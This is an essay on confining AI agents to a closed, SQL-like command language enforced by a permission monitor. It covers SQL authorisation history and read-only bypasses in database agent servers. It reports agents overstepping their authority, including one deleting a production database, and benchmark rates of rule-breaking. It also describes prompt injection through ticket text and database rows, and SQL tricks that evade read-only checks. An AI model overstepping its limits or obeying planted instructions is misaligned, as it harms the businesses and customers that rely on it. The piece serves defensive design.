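# Restricting an AI agent to a closed command language with permissions checked by statement type, on the model of SQL

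## The proposal and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions and issuing them through software tools. It can, for example, search a mailbox, edit a file or refund a payment. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, finds the requests for action in that text, passes them to the outside system and returns the results to the model. This repeats until the model stops.

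One proposal for limiting such agents is modeled on SQL, the standard database language, which has different kinds of statement for reading data, changing data, changing the database's structure and changing users' permissions. The agent would act only by writing statements in a small formal language with similar divisions, and an ordinary program would check each statement before it runs and decide whether to allow it.

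Most agents now act through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run one function of an outside system, with arguments. A help-desk agent that refunds 38 euros on order 5519 produces something like this:

```json
{ "name": "issue_refund", "arguments": { "order": 5519, "amount": 38 } }
```

Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside systems, a server publishes a list of its tools. Each entry has a name and a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), calls the tools "model-controlled", meaning the model chooses which one to call based on the prompt and context. If the model names an unknown tool or sends a malformed request, the server returns an error.

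Some form-checking already exists, but it can be very limited. One of the specification's example tools, `execute_sql`, takes its query as a plain string, so its schema accepts both a query that lists ten customers and one that deletes the customer table.

### Why a rule in the prompt does not bind

Writing "never delete anything" in an agent's prompt makes a delete call less likely but does not prevent one. The prompt is the text the model receives, made up of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of any earlier tool calls. The harness does not check calls against the rule in the prompt, so if the model produces a delete call anyway, the harness runs it.

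In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports the founder's account that the agent was on a routine task and did not ask for confirmation. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) quotes the agent's later reply, in which it said it had a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. The agent made the deletion through the programming interface of Railway, the hosting provider, and not through git, a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule as worded arguably did not cover it.

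What let the deletion through was an access token, the credential that software presents in place of a password. Railway told Chandler that this one carried full permissions. A token without the right to delete storage would have stopped the same call, whatever the model had made of its instructions. (The agent's "confession" deserves little weight as an explanation, since it is more generated text and not a log of what caused the call. Railway has since restored the data and put a delay on such deletions.)

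*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, for instance by making a payment that still lacked a signature. When the user stated the rule in the request, the models broke it in 4.7% of runs, and in 8.5% when the harness pushed them to finish. When the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to, they broke it in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% under the same pressure. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the agent had seen the rule's text before it first used a work tool. A second model reviewed 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. With the rule in a document and pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

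Those tasks forced a choice between the rule and the goal. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) always left a permitted way to finish, but agents still went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Setting the models to reason longer made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The tasks were based on 44 documented cases of overstepping, so 19.2% should not be read as the rate in everyday use. Neither should the 43% to 61% that Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found among their more capable models in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. They deliberately planted tempting shortcuts and left most of the limits implied, so their result is weaker evidence about written rules.

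Writing the limits into the prompt does help. When Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, removed the sentence that declared what the user had authorised, out-of-scope actions by the coding agent Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. But a zero rate on one set of tasks does not guarantee a zero rate on another. In the trials of *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents whose prompts contained an explicit prohibition still chose the unsafe action 12.9% of the time, or 4.6% without one outlying scenario about deleting backups. A prompt rule is therefore worth having, but some violations will remain. If a shop handles ten thousand tickets a month and its agent ignores a rule once in a thousand tickets, it will have about ten violations a month and no way to predict which tickets they will affect.

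All this happens without an attacker. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket, and the agent follows them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that this happens because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

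Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form and the database executes it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the statement and the user's input separately so that the engine cannot interpret the input as an instruction, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. A prompt has no such separation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that a technical director at the NCSC therefore advised defenders to concentrate on reducing the impact of attacks that they may never fully prevent.

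A closed command language is a measure of that kind. It limits what a model can do once planted text has swayed it, but does nothing to prevent the swaying. It applies the same limits when the model makes an honest misjudgement. This matters because, in the paired tasks of Zhang and colleagues, ordinary pressures led agents out of bounds more often (23.5%) than malicious injections did (17.6%).

### Checks outside the model

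Authorisation is the decision whether a particular user or agent may perform a particular operation on a particular object. It is based on privileges, which are recorded rights that each cover one kind of operation on one object. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish authorisation from the availability of a tool. The PocketOS agent had a delete function available, but nobody had decided that it should use it.

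A reference monitor is a trusted program that checks every action before it happens and allows or denies it. The idea is much older than language models, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies it to agents by placing the monitor at the point where the agent invokes its tools. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a monitor holds a set *C* of tools and allows a request to use tool *t* if and only if *t* is in *C* and the arguments meet the contract for *t*. If the contract caps refunds at 50 euros, the monitor allows a refund of 38 euros and blocks one of 380. Its decision does not depend on the prompt or the model's reasons for the refund. The check runs between the call and its execution, and no wording in the model's input can alter it, so it enforces the limit in a way that an instruction does not.

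A reference monitor controls only the actions that pass through it. Complete mediation requires that no action reach a system except through the monitor, and this condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the monitor guards `issue_refund`, but the agent also has a command line and can read a file that holds the payment provider's password. The agent can then refund any sum without calling `issue_refund`. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) makes the condition precise by defining an action as closed if and only if every available path that could produce an equivalent effect is either governed by the authorisation procedure or denied. A path's effect is what it changes or discloses, whatever the path is called. Zhou and Zhang point out that the condition is harder to meet for agents than for older software because one agent action may set off effects across several tools, other agents and outside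 services.

### Grammars and parsing

A grammar is a finite set of rules for building strings. Here is one for a machine that controls two doors:

```
command → "lock" door | "unlock" door
door    → "front" | "back"
```

The arrow means "may consist of" and the bar means "or". These rules generate four commands. A language is closed, as the term is used here, if a fixed grammar generates every statement the machine will execute and the machine rejects everything else. The machine would reject "Lock front and email the caretaker", although it is grammatical English, because the rules don't generate it. A closed language need not be small. Adding a rule that lets a command consist of two commands separated by a semicolon would make the number of possible commands infinite, but none of them could send an email.

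Parsing determines whether the grammar generates a given string and, if so, through which rules. For `unlock back`, the parser finds that the string belongs to the language and is an unlocking command whose object is the back door. If the designer has assigned a class to each kind of command, the parser also returns the class, so nobody has to guess it from the wording. This works only if the grammar gives each statement a single class.

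Parsing doesn't establish anything else, such as whether this caller is authorised to unlock the back door or whether the building has one. Some formal languages also don't sort commands into useful classes. For example, the shell command `sh cleanup.sh` parses, but its form doesn't show what the script deletes.

### The claim

The proposal is that if every action an agent takes is a statement in a closed grammar, and the grammar determines the statement's class, then a program can decide whether the statement is authorised before it runs. The basic classes are read, write, schema and permission. A schema statement changes which objects, fields or tools exist, and a permission statement changes who may do what.

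The procedure *D*(*s*, *P*, *H*) returns "allow" or "deny", where *s* is the parsed statement, *P* the recorded privileges and *H* the monitor's record of what it has already allowed. All three are available before *s* runs. *D* may return "allow" only if *P* covers every effect *s* will have. Some recent designs come close to this. For example, *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy language with a formally verified core, in which a monitor checks each proposed call against the installed policy and its records of earlier calls.

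Put this way, the claim is false for a given design if some action reaches a system without having been a statement, as with the password in the file. It is also false if a statement does more than its class covers. For example, an agent that "reads" a web address may confirm an order, because some sites act when an address is visited. The claim covers less if the permission decision depends on something that can be learned only by running the statement, such as whether the document the agent is about to open contains medical records.

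The claim is about the agent's authority, not its good judgement. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested an external monitor on file deletion. The monitor kept every deletion within the permitted scope, but it could not distinguish a proper deletion within that scope from one that somebody had induced the agent to make.

### Ticket 812

An online shop has an agent that answers support tickets. In ticket 812, customer 204 writes that a kettle from order 5519 arrived broken and asks for the 38 euros back. The shop's software puts the ticket's text in the agent's prompt, so the agent needs no tool to read it. This also means that anyone who can open a ticket can write into the prompt.

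The agent may read this customer's orders, issue one refund of at most 50 euros per ticket, and reply only to the ticket's author. It may not add tools or grant rights. The system includes those two functions because the shop's administrators also use it.

| Tool | Data it touches | What it does | Limit on ticket 812 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_orders(customer)` | Order records: items, prices, addresses | Returns a customer's orders | Customer 204 only |
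| `issue_refund(order, amount)` | Payment records | Returns money to the buyer | At most 50 euros, once |
| `send_reply(recipient, text)` | Outgoing messages | Sends a message | Only to the ticket's author |
| `add_tool(definition)` | The list of tools | Makes a new tool available | Never |
| `grant_right(agent, right)` | The recorded privileges | Gives an agent a further right | Never |

A normal run needs three calls: read the orders of customer 204, refund 38 euros on order 5519, and reply to the customer. An attacker could end the ticket with a line, disguised as a note from the shop's management, that tells the model to refund 380 euros and send another customer's orders to an outside address. If the model follows that line, the monitor can refuse the refund based on the amount alone. To refuse the calls that read and send the other customer's orders, it needs to identify who wrote the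 ticket from the shop's records, because the attacker controls the ticket's text. The monitor can stop a second refund of 38 euros only if it has a record of the first, since the two calls look identical.

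## How SQL decides whether a statement may run

SQL courses usually sort the language's statements into four groups: queries, manipulation statements, definition statements and control statements. The shop in ticket 812 might run one of each:

```sql
-- query
SELECT item, price FROM orders WHERE customer = 204;
-- manipulation
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE order_id = 5519;
-- definition
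CREATE TABLE refunds (order_id integer, ticket integer, amount numeric);
-- control
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO support_agent;
```

The proposal's read, write, schema and permission classes are modelled on these groups, in the same order. Textbooks often call the groups sublanguages, meaning restricted parts of a larger language, each with its own grammar and a narrower purpose. Databases make almost no use of the groups when authorising a statement. Their checks are more detailed than a rule by group, such as one that lets an analyst run queries and nothing else.

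### The statement classes and the standard

The way courses group SQL statements is a convention, and it varies. An O'Reilly handbook describes three groups instead of four and puts SELECT under manipulation with INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE. Oracle's manual for its old 9i database discusses GRANT and REVOKE among the definition statements, although most courses put them under control.

Instead of the taught division, the framework volume of the international SQL standard (ISO/IEC, 2011) lists eight classes of statements by function: schema, data, transaction, control, connection, session, diagnostics and dynamic. Queries and updates are both data statements. "Control" means control over the order in which statements run, so in the standard's main volume the class contains only CALL, which invokes a procedure, and RETURN, which gives back a function's value. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023)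 still has a clause that classifies statements by function.

GRANT has no class of its own in the standard. It is a schema statement, because the standard treats a privilege as an object inside a schema, and schema statements are the ones that create, alter and drop such objects. The committee text of the 1992 version, *Database Language SQL*, already names privileges beside tables and views among the things that a schema definition creates. (The 1999 edition defines GRANT in a chapter on access control, but the chapters are not statement classes.)

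| Statement | As usually taught | SEQUEL 2 (1976) | ISO standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | Query, or manipulation | Query | Data |
| UPDATE | Manipulation | Manipulation | Data |
| CREATE TABLE | Definition | Definition | Schema |
| GRANT | Control | Control | Schema |
| Starting a transaction | Often a fifth group | Control | Transaction |

The SQL standard classes both CREATE TABLE and GRANT as schema statements. If a designer copied the standard's classes into an agent's command language and allowed the agent to run schema statements so that it could create a table, the agent would also be allowed to run GRANT. A separate class for permission statements is a good idea, but the designer would have to add it.

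SEQUEL 2, the third column of the table, is the direct ancestor of SQL. IBM researchers built it for System R, an experimental database of the 1970s. The first SEQUEL was a query language. *SEQUEL 2*, the 1976 paper by Chamberlin, Astrahan and colleagues, added data manipulation, definition and control, and its subtitle calls the result "a unified approach" to all three. The researchers wanted a single syntax so that a casual user could learn the simplest queries and a database administrator could go on to the rest without changing language. They used "data sublanguage" to mean the whole of SEQUEL 2, as embedded in a general programming language such as PL/I.

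The grammar in the paper's appendix sorts statements into query, manipulation, definition, control and cursor statements (a cursor lets a program step through a result row by row). These classes organize the description of the language, but its rules let a statement of one class contain statements of another. An insertion may contain a query, and a view definition always does. A trigger, which is a set of statements that the database runs automatically when some event occurs, is classed as a control statement, but its body may contain statements of any class, including a deletion that runs later. Permission to run all control statements would be strange to grant, because the class also includes GRANT and REVOKE, data integrity rules, and the statements that begin and end a transaction.

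### From the text of a statement to a decision

Suppose that the shop's agent sends this statement, which marks orders as refunded if the `refunds` table lists them under ticket 812:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'refunded'
WHERE order_id IN
  (SELECT order_id FROM refunds WHERE ticket = 812);
```

It has the same form as an example by Chamberlin and colleagues, in which an UPDATE gives a ten per cent raise to every employee whose number appears in a separate table of candidates. The steps below follow PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.

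The parser finds an UPDATE whose target is `orders`, with one assignment and a condition that contains a query on `refunds`. It has not yet checked whether either table exists. If the text doesn't fit the grammar, the process ends here with a syntax error.

The database resolves each name by looking it up in its catalogue, the internal tables that record which tables, columns and functions exist. Two schemas may each have a table called `orders`, so the database has to determine which one the statement refers to. It also matches each column to its table; the first `order_id` belongs to `orders` and the second to `refunds`.

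This step can change what a statement means even when its text and parse stay the same, because its meaning also depends on the catalogue. Suppose the column in `refunds` were called `order_no`. SQL would find no `order_id` in the inner table, so it would look in the outer statement and use the one from `orders`. The statement would still be valid, but the inner query would return each order's own number whenever `refunds` had any row for ticket 812. The condition would then hold for every order, and the database would mark the whole table as refunded.

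**Deriving the required privileges.** With the names settled, the database can list what the statement needs. PostgreSQL requires the UPDATE privilege on each column that the statement assigns, and the SELECT privilege on each column whose values it reads in an expression or condition:

| Part of the statement | Privilege it requires |
|---|---|
| `SET status = 'refunded'` | UPDATE on `orders.status` |
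| `WHERE order_id IN` | SELECT on `orders.order_id` |
| `SELECT order_id FROM refunds` | SELECT on `refunds.order_id` |
| `WHERE ticket = 812` | SELECT on `refunds.ticket` |

SQL compares the privileges a statement needs with those the user has. The record of each privilege lists the object, the operation, the user who holds it, the user who granted it and whether the holder may pass it on, according to *SQL Authorizationid*, a chapter of a handbook on the 1999 SQL standard that the database company CrateDB republishes. Users can exercise privileges granted to them directly, to any role they have, or to PUBLIC, which stands for everybody. A privilege on a whole table covers all its columns.

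If *R*(*s*) is the set of privileges that statement *s* requires and *P*(*u*) the set that user *u* can exercise, the rule is:

> allow *s* if and only if *R*(*s*) ⊆ *P*(*u*)

This is a simple case of the decision procedure *D* described earlier. It makes no use of the history *H*, since the database does not consider what the user ran before. (A PostgreSQL superuser skips the comparison altogether, which is a good reason never to connect an agent as one.)

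If the user lacks any privilege a statement requires, the whole statement fails and no row changes. Suppose the agent may read and update `orders` but has no privilege on `refunds`. The database refuses an UPDATE that changes only the `orders` rows that appear in `refunds`. A check of only the keyword and the target table would have allowed it, and the agent could then have worked out which orders appear in `refunds` by looking at which rows had changed. Checking every required privilege prevents this disclosure.

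The ISO/IEC SQL standard calls the corresponding requirements Access Rules. They must hold before the rules for a statement's run-time effect can apply successfully. The standard reports a failed Access Rule under the same error condition as a syntax error, and it lets only a user with some privilege on an object discover that the object exists. PostgreSQL returns different errors for a missing table and a forbidden one, which can reveal a table's existence to a user with no privileges on it.

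The comparison would not have stopped the statement with the misnamed column, because an agent that may update `orders.status` may update it in every row. It also concerns only one statement at a time. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976), which set out the design of authorisation for System R, excluded from the start the problem of stopping an authorised user from copying data to a place where unauthorised users could read it.

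System R looked up a user's privileges on a table at the first access in each transaction and kept the result until the transaction ended. If a privilege was revoked after that lookup, the revocation had no effect until the transaction was over. Griffiths and Wade accepted this because accesses are frequent and revocations rare, so a fresh lookup each time would nearly always have been wasted work. Under the same rule, an agent could keep using a revoked privilege for as long as it kept its transaction open.

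### Who granted what: the grant graph

The comparison depends on the set *P*(*u*) being correct, and keeping it correct is harder than it looks. System R had no central administrator in the usual sense. A table's creator held every right to it and could grant some of those rights to others. A grant could include the grant option, which let the recipient pass the right on. The grants on a table therefore form a graph in which the points are users and each grant is an arrow from giver to recipient. Every arrow can be traced back to the table's creator.

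Suppose that Olga created the table `orders`, Marek manages the support team, and the third user is the support agent. These four statements run in order:

1. Olga grants SELECT and UPDATE to Marek, with the grant option.
2. Olga grants SELECT and UPDATE to the agent.
3. Marek grants SELECT to the agent.
4. Olga revokes SELECT and UPDATE from the agent.

After the fourth statement, the agent has lost UPDATE but still has SELECT. Griffiths and Wade define a revocation as leaving the database in the state it would have reached if the revoked grant had never been made. Without statement 2, the agent would still have received SELECT from Marek in statement 3. PostgreSQL behaves the same way today, since a REVOKE removes only the grants that its issuer made. So a successful REVOKE doesn't show that the agent has lost the right, and Olga has to query the database to find out what the agent can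 still do.

If the revoked user had passed the right on, the same definition requires the database to remove the onward grants too, unless something else supports them. Checking whether the revoked user still holds the right from anyone else is not enough, because grants can run in a circle. Suppose Marek grants SELECT to his colleague Nadia with the grant option, and Nadia grants it back to him. Olga then revokes Marek's right. With that check alone, the database would find Nadia's grant to Marek and leave it in place, so both would keep a right supported only by their grants to each other.

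Griffiths and Wade solved this with timestamps. A grant that passes on a right survives only if the person who made it had already received the right through a grant that is still in force. Nadia granted the right to Marek after he granted it to her, so her grant cannot support his. The database removes his grant, then removes hers because it has lost its support.

Their own worked example shows how finely this cuts. User X receives rights on a table from A at time 15, from B at time 20 and from C at time 30, and grants READ, INSERT and DELETE to Y at time 25:

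| Recipient | Granted by | READ | INSERT | DELETE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 15 | 15 | none |
| X | B | 20 | none | 20 |
| Y | X | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| X | C | 30 | none | 30 |

At time 35, B revokes everything it gave to X. X can still delete rows because C granted it DELETE at time 30. But X gave DELETE to Y at time 25, when X had that permission only from B. Y therefore loses DELETE and keeps READ and INSERT, which A's earlier grant supports.

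The original algorithm had a fault, which Ronald Fagin corrected in 1978. When the same person granted the same right to the same recipient twice, the database kept only the earlier timestamp. Suppose Marek receives SELECT from Olga at time 10 and grants it to the agent at time 20. He receives it again from another colleague, Piotr, at time 30, and grants it to the agent again at time 40. The database records only time 20 for Marek's grants to the agent. When Olga revokes her grant, Marek's remaining right dates from time 30, which is too late to support a grant made at time 20, so the agent loses SELECT. By the algorithm's own definition, the agent should have kept it, because Piotr's grant and Marek's second one would have given the agent the right even if Olga had never made her grant. The error was a safe one, since it refused access that should have been allowed. Fagin's version keeps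 every repeated grant, and he proved it correct.

Designers have also disagreed about whether a revocation should spread. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a form of revocation that leaves onward grants in place. By default, PostgreSQL refuses a revocation that would take rights away from further users unless the issuer adds CASCADE. That default makes sense for people, who may rely on a right that somebody passed to them months ago. It is less suitable when somebody needs to cut off a misbehaving agent quickly, because the first command may fail and have to be reissued with CASCADE.

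### Granting part of a table

Privileges apply to tables and columns. The shop's rule for ticket 812 is narrower: the agent may read the orders of customer 204 only. SQL's oldest way to express such a rule is a view, a named query that users can treat like a table:

```sql
CREATE VIEW orders_204 AS
  SELECT order_id, item, price
  FROM orders WHERE customer = 204;

GRANT SELECT ON orders_204 TO support_agent;
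```

The agent can now read three columns of one customer's orders without holding any privilege on `orders`. When the customer places another order, it shows up in the view at once, because the view is not a copy. A view can also disclose a summary, such as the average salary in each department, without disclosing individual salaries.

When the agent queries the view, the database checks two sets of rights. The agent needs SELECT on the view. The view's own query reads `orders`, which the agent isn't allowed to read, so the database checks that query against the rights of the person who defined the view. Griffiths and Wade describe this as evaluating the view in the authorisation context of its definer. To keep anyone from gaining rights this way, System R limited the definer's rights on a new view to those the definer already held on every table underneath. If the definer later lost all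 rights to one of those tables, System R dropped the view.

By default, PostgreSQL still checks the view owner's rights on the underlying tables, but since version 15 the owner can have it check the caller's rights instead. Its documentation also describes how a view can leak the rows it hides. A user who can create functions can call one in a query on the view, and the database may run that function on hidden rows before applying the view's own condition. The `security_barrier` option prevents this.

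Writing one view per customer would be tedious. Chamberlin and colleagues let the word USER inside a view stand for whoever is running the query, so a single view can show each employee only the people in their own department. INGRES, another database of the period, didn't use views for this but added each user's restriction to the query as an extra condition. PostgreSQL's row-level security policies work in much the same way today. Neither method helps the shop directly, because its agent connects as the same database user for every ticket, and the username doesn't show whether the ticket is for customer 204 or customer 205. The shop would have to pass the customer's identity to the database in a form the agent cannot change.

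### Statements that do more than their first word suggests

The 1976 paper describes a program that passes a person's typed statements to the database. If the first word is SELECT, the program prepares to display rows. Otherwise, it just has the statement executed. This test suited the program, which only needed to know whether rows would come back. It would have failed as a test of whether a statement was harmless, even then, because reading a row in SEQUEL 2 could fire a trigger that changed other tables.

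The standard has since dropped triggers on reading, and allows them only on insertion, deletion and update. But current PostgreSQL has other statements that look like reads and are not. One kind puts the change in a WITH clause, which defines a temporary result for the main query to use:

```sql
WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer = 204
  RETURNING order_id
)
SELECT count(*) FROM gone;
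```

The statement deletes every order that customer 204 ever placed, even though its first word is WITH, its main statement is a SELECT, and its output is a single number. PostgreSQL carries out the deletion in full even if the main query never uses its result. A filter that checks only the first word might well allow the statement, but the parser finds the DELETE, and the derived list of privileges includes DELETE on `orders`. The grammar is enough to catch this case, provided that the check uses the whole parse.

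A function call is harder, because the parse does not show what the function does:

```sql
SELECT close_account(204);
```

The database can derive from this text only that the user needs the EXECUTE privilege on `close_account`. The function's body may be a harmless query or a series of deletions. PostgreSQL lets developers declare a function free of side effects, but by default it treats a function as able to do anything, including change the database. It also grants EXECUTE on every new function to PUBLIC unless the owner revokes it. Some built-in functions also act on the system. For example, `SELECT pg_terminate_backend(4711)` ends another session if the caller has the rights to do so.

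An ordinary PostgreSQL function runs with its caller's rights, so the database applies the same check to each statement in the function's body just before running it. If `close_account` tries to delete from `orders` and the agent has no DELETE privilege on that table, the call fails and the database undoes any changes the function had made to its tables. The privileges are still enforced, but some checks now happen after the outer statement has started. This delay has little effect on changes inside the database, but it is a serious problem if the function has already sent an email, because the database cannot undo that.

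A function can also run with its owner's rights if the owner marks it SECURITY DEFINER. The caller then needs EXECUTE on the function but no privileges on the tables it uses. System R had the same facility for compiled programs. The database checked a program's statements against its author's rights, and the author could then grant others a privilege called RUN. This let a clerk run a program that updated salaries without having the right to update them directly.

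This is risky if nobody has read the function, but it is also one of the shop's best tools. The agent should have no UPDATE privilege on payment records. It can instead have EXECUTE on a function `issue_refund(order, amount)` that rejects amounts over 50 euros, checks that the ticket has had no earlier refund, and only then writes to the payment table. Chamberlin and colleagues recommended granting the right to run a program, and withholding the general right to update, for tables where one update should always be accompanied by other actions.

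The security of the arrangement then depends on the function's body. If the body builds an SQL statement out of text supplied by the caller, the caller can do anything that the owner can. When a program executed a statement received as text at run time, System R checked the statement against the rights of the person running the program, because the program's author could not have known what the statement would be. Inside a SECURITY DEFINER function, PostgreSQL checks such a statement against the owner's rights instead. Its documentation also warns owners to fix the list of schemas in which the function looks up names. Otherwise a caller may create a table or function with the same name as the intended one in a schema that is searched earlier, and the owner's code will use it.

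Some effects do not appear in the statement or in any function it calls. For example, an `orders` table may refer to a `customers` table and be set up so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. In PostgreSQL, a user with the DELETE privilege on `customers` can then delete rows from `orders` without any privilege on `orders`, using a statement that names only `customers`.

### What the grammar contributes

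In all these cases, privileges on named objects determine which statements may run. Grouping statements into query, manipulation, definition and control does not affect which ones PostgreSQL allows. A user who lacks the DELETE privilege on `orders` cannot delete from it, whether the statement starts with DELETE, WITH or SELECT, unless someone with that privilege has set up a function or a linked table that does it for them.

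An SQL statement names its tables and columns in known positions, so the database can list the privileges the statement needs before touching any rows. An operating system can enforce permissions on a program without analysing its text, by checking each file as the program opens it, but the permissions the program needs then become known only as it runs. The SQL list is complete for the names in the statement. When a name stands for code, as `close_account` does, parsing the statement doesn't show what that code does, so somebody has to supply that information.

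All the tools in ticket 812 are of that second kind. `issue_refund` is a name for code, and the call doesn't show that the code writes to payment records or sends the customer an automatic email. Before a monitor can check permissions for these tools as PostgreSQL does for an UPDATE, the shop has to write down which objects each tool reads and changes, and whose rights it runs with.

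## How read-only modes for database agents failed

Several products already apply a version of the proposal with two classes of statement, reads and everything else. They let an agent query a database with SQL it writes itself, and their developers promise that only reads will run. Most are Model Context Protocol servers that take the SQL as a plain string. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported ways to bypass the restrictions in at least six of these products.

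Parameterised queries don't help here, because the model writes the whole statement, not just the values in it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) points out that a conventional application would not run arbitrary SQL from its users, but agents often need tools that can. The server has to determine from the statement whether it is a read, or rely on the database to refuse writes.

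### Several statements in one submission

Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL relied on read-only transactions to prevent writes. A transaction is a group of statements that the database completes or undoes together, and PostgreSQL refuses most kinds of write inside a read-only one. For each call, the server opened a read-only transaction, ran the agent's SQL string without inspecting it, and rolled the transaction back.

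The weakness was that the server's database driver accepted several statements in one string, separated by semicolons. Datadog Security Labs showed that if the first statement ended the transaction, the next could delete every table. The server's rollback then had no effect, because no transaction was open.

The fix sends the agent's SQL as a prepared statement. PostgreSQL parses a prepared statement before running it and allows only one SQL command in it. The fix also closes the connection after every call. The old server reused open connections for successive callers, so one caller could set a one-millisecond time limit and make the next caller's queries fail. A database account without write privileges would have protected the tables but not prevented this, because users can change their own session's settings without write privileges.

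A researcher reported the fault eight days after the server's release in November 2024. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but the published package stayed unpatched. In August 2025 it still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

pgAdmin, a program for administering PostgreSQL databases, had the same fault in its AI assistant, catalogued as CVE-2026-12045 (CVE numbers identify publicly known software vulnerabilities). The consequences could be worse there, because the assistant works with the database rights of the person using it, often an administrator. According to the advisory that Lutra Security reproduces, an attacker who could write to a single table could plant text there. When an administrator later asked the assistant about the table, the model could submit the attacker's SQL with the administrator's rights. If those were superuser rights, the attack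 extended to running operating system commands on the database server.

PostgreSQL's *pgAdmin 4 v9.16 Released* lists the first fix, which required the assistant's SQL to parse as exactly one statement beginning with SELECT, WITH, EXPLAIN, SHOW, VALUES or TABLE. The developers kept the read-only transaction as a second barrier, which was still necessary because a statement beginning with WITH can contain a DELETE.

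### Two parsers that disagree

That fix lasted one release. pgAdmin checked the SQL with sqlparse, a Python library, but PostgreSQL then parsed the same string with its own parser, which ended some quoted strings at different points. NVD's *CVE-2026-17351 Detail* describes an input that sqlparse classified as a single SELECT containing a long quoted string. PostgreSQL ended the quoted string earlier and ran the rest of the text as three further statements, the first of which closed the read-only transaction.

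The next attempted fix had no effect. It requested a prepared statement from the database driver, so that PostgreSQL itself would reject a string with several statements. But the driver silently ignores that request when a certain connection setting is blank, as it is by default in pgAdmin. The final fix gives the setting an explicit value on a connection that only the assistant uses. In a test against a live PostgreSQL 18 database, the malicious input succeeded under the default setting and failed under the new one.

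pgAdmin's *Version 9.17* (2026) lists a similar mismatch in the program's import and export tool. There, a check on balanced parentheses treated a backslash differently from the program that ran the command, and an attacker could use the difference to run operating system commands.

### First words and forbidden words

ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had a tool named `run_sql_readonly`. The tool converted its input to capitals, rejected it if it contained any string on a fixed list of forbidden ones, and otherwise accepted it if the first word was a permitted one such as SELECT. It then sent the original text to MySQL over a connection that allowed several statements at once. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki describes submitting a SELECT followed by a statement that renamed a table. The tool accepted this input because SELECT was permitted and the forbidden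 list did not include renaming.

OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) names other statements missing from the forbidden list, including ones that lock tables and end other users' sessions. Its technical data indicate that the fix changed both the validator and the code that sets up database connections. Either half of the fault would have mattered alone. Even when only one statement is allowed, a write that begins with a permitted word can get through if the forbidden list has gaps.

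Akamai reviewed about 300 official Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers with an automated, AI-supported tool and found more servers that checked only the start of a query. The MCP server for the database Apache Pinot checked only that a query began with SELECT. The one for Apache Doris validated only the first portion of a query. It also put a database name supplied by the caller in front of the SQL without checking it, so an attacker could include whole statements in the name.

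AWS Labs' PostgreSQL server runs in read-only mode by default, which it enforced by searching the whole input for a list of forbidden words and functions. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-85787* (4 September 2026) reports that the list was incomplete and that crafted SQL could modify data. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* compares the code before and after the fix. The old version blocked the SET statement, which changes session settings, but it looked for "set" only as a separate word, so it missed the function `set_config`, which does the same thing. Double quotation marks around a function's name could also hide it from the search.

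AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a second bulletin published five days later, reported that the read-only mode had also let through a form of the COPY statement that passes data to an operating system command on the database server. The fault affected self-managed databases where the agent's role was a superuser or had the specific right to run such commands. A read-only transaction would not have stopped the statement, because PostgreSQL treats copying data out of a table as a read.

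Version 1.1.7 fixed both faults, mainly by adding to the list. The list now covers `set_config`, the COPY form, and a family of functions that connect to other databases, and the check handles quoted names. This closes the known gaps but keeps the design that produced them, so a database extension can still add a function that isn't on the list. AWS Labs' *Amazon Aurora Postgres MCP Server* documentation describes the list as a best-effort measure, "not a security boundary".

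AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) describes a similar problem in the sister server for MySQL, where comments placed inside a statement could get it past the read-only check.

Developers still build agents around lists of blocked statement types. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes an agent that turns questions into SQL and blocks nine kinds of statement: INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE, CREATE, ALTER, DROP, TRUNCATE and REPLACE. The list does not include GRANT, COPY or any functions.

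### Effects hidden in function calls

A check also has to cover the functions a statement calls. Postgres MCP Pro, another server for PostgreSQL, did much of this properly. In its restricted mode, it parsed the SQL into a tree, accepted only node types and functions on an allowlist, and ran the accepted statements in a read-only transaction.

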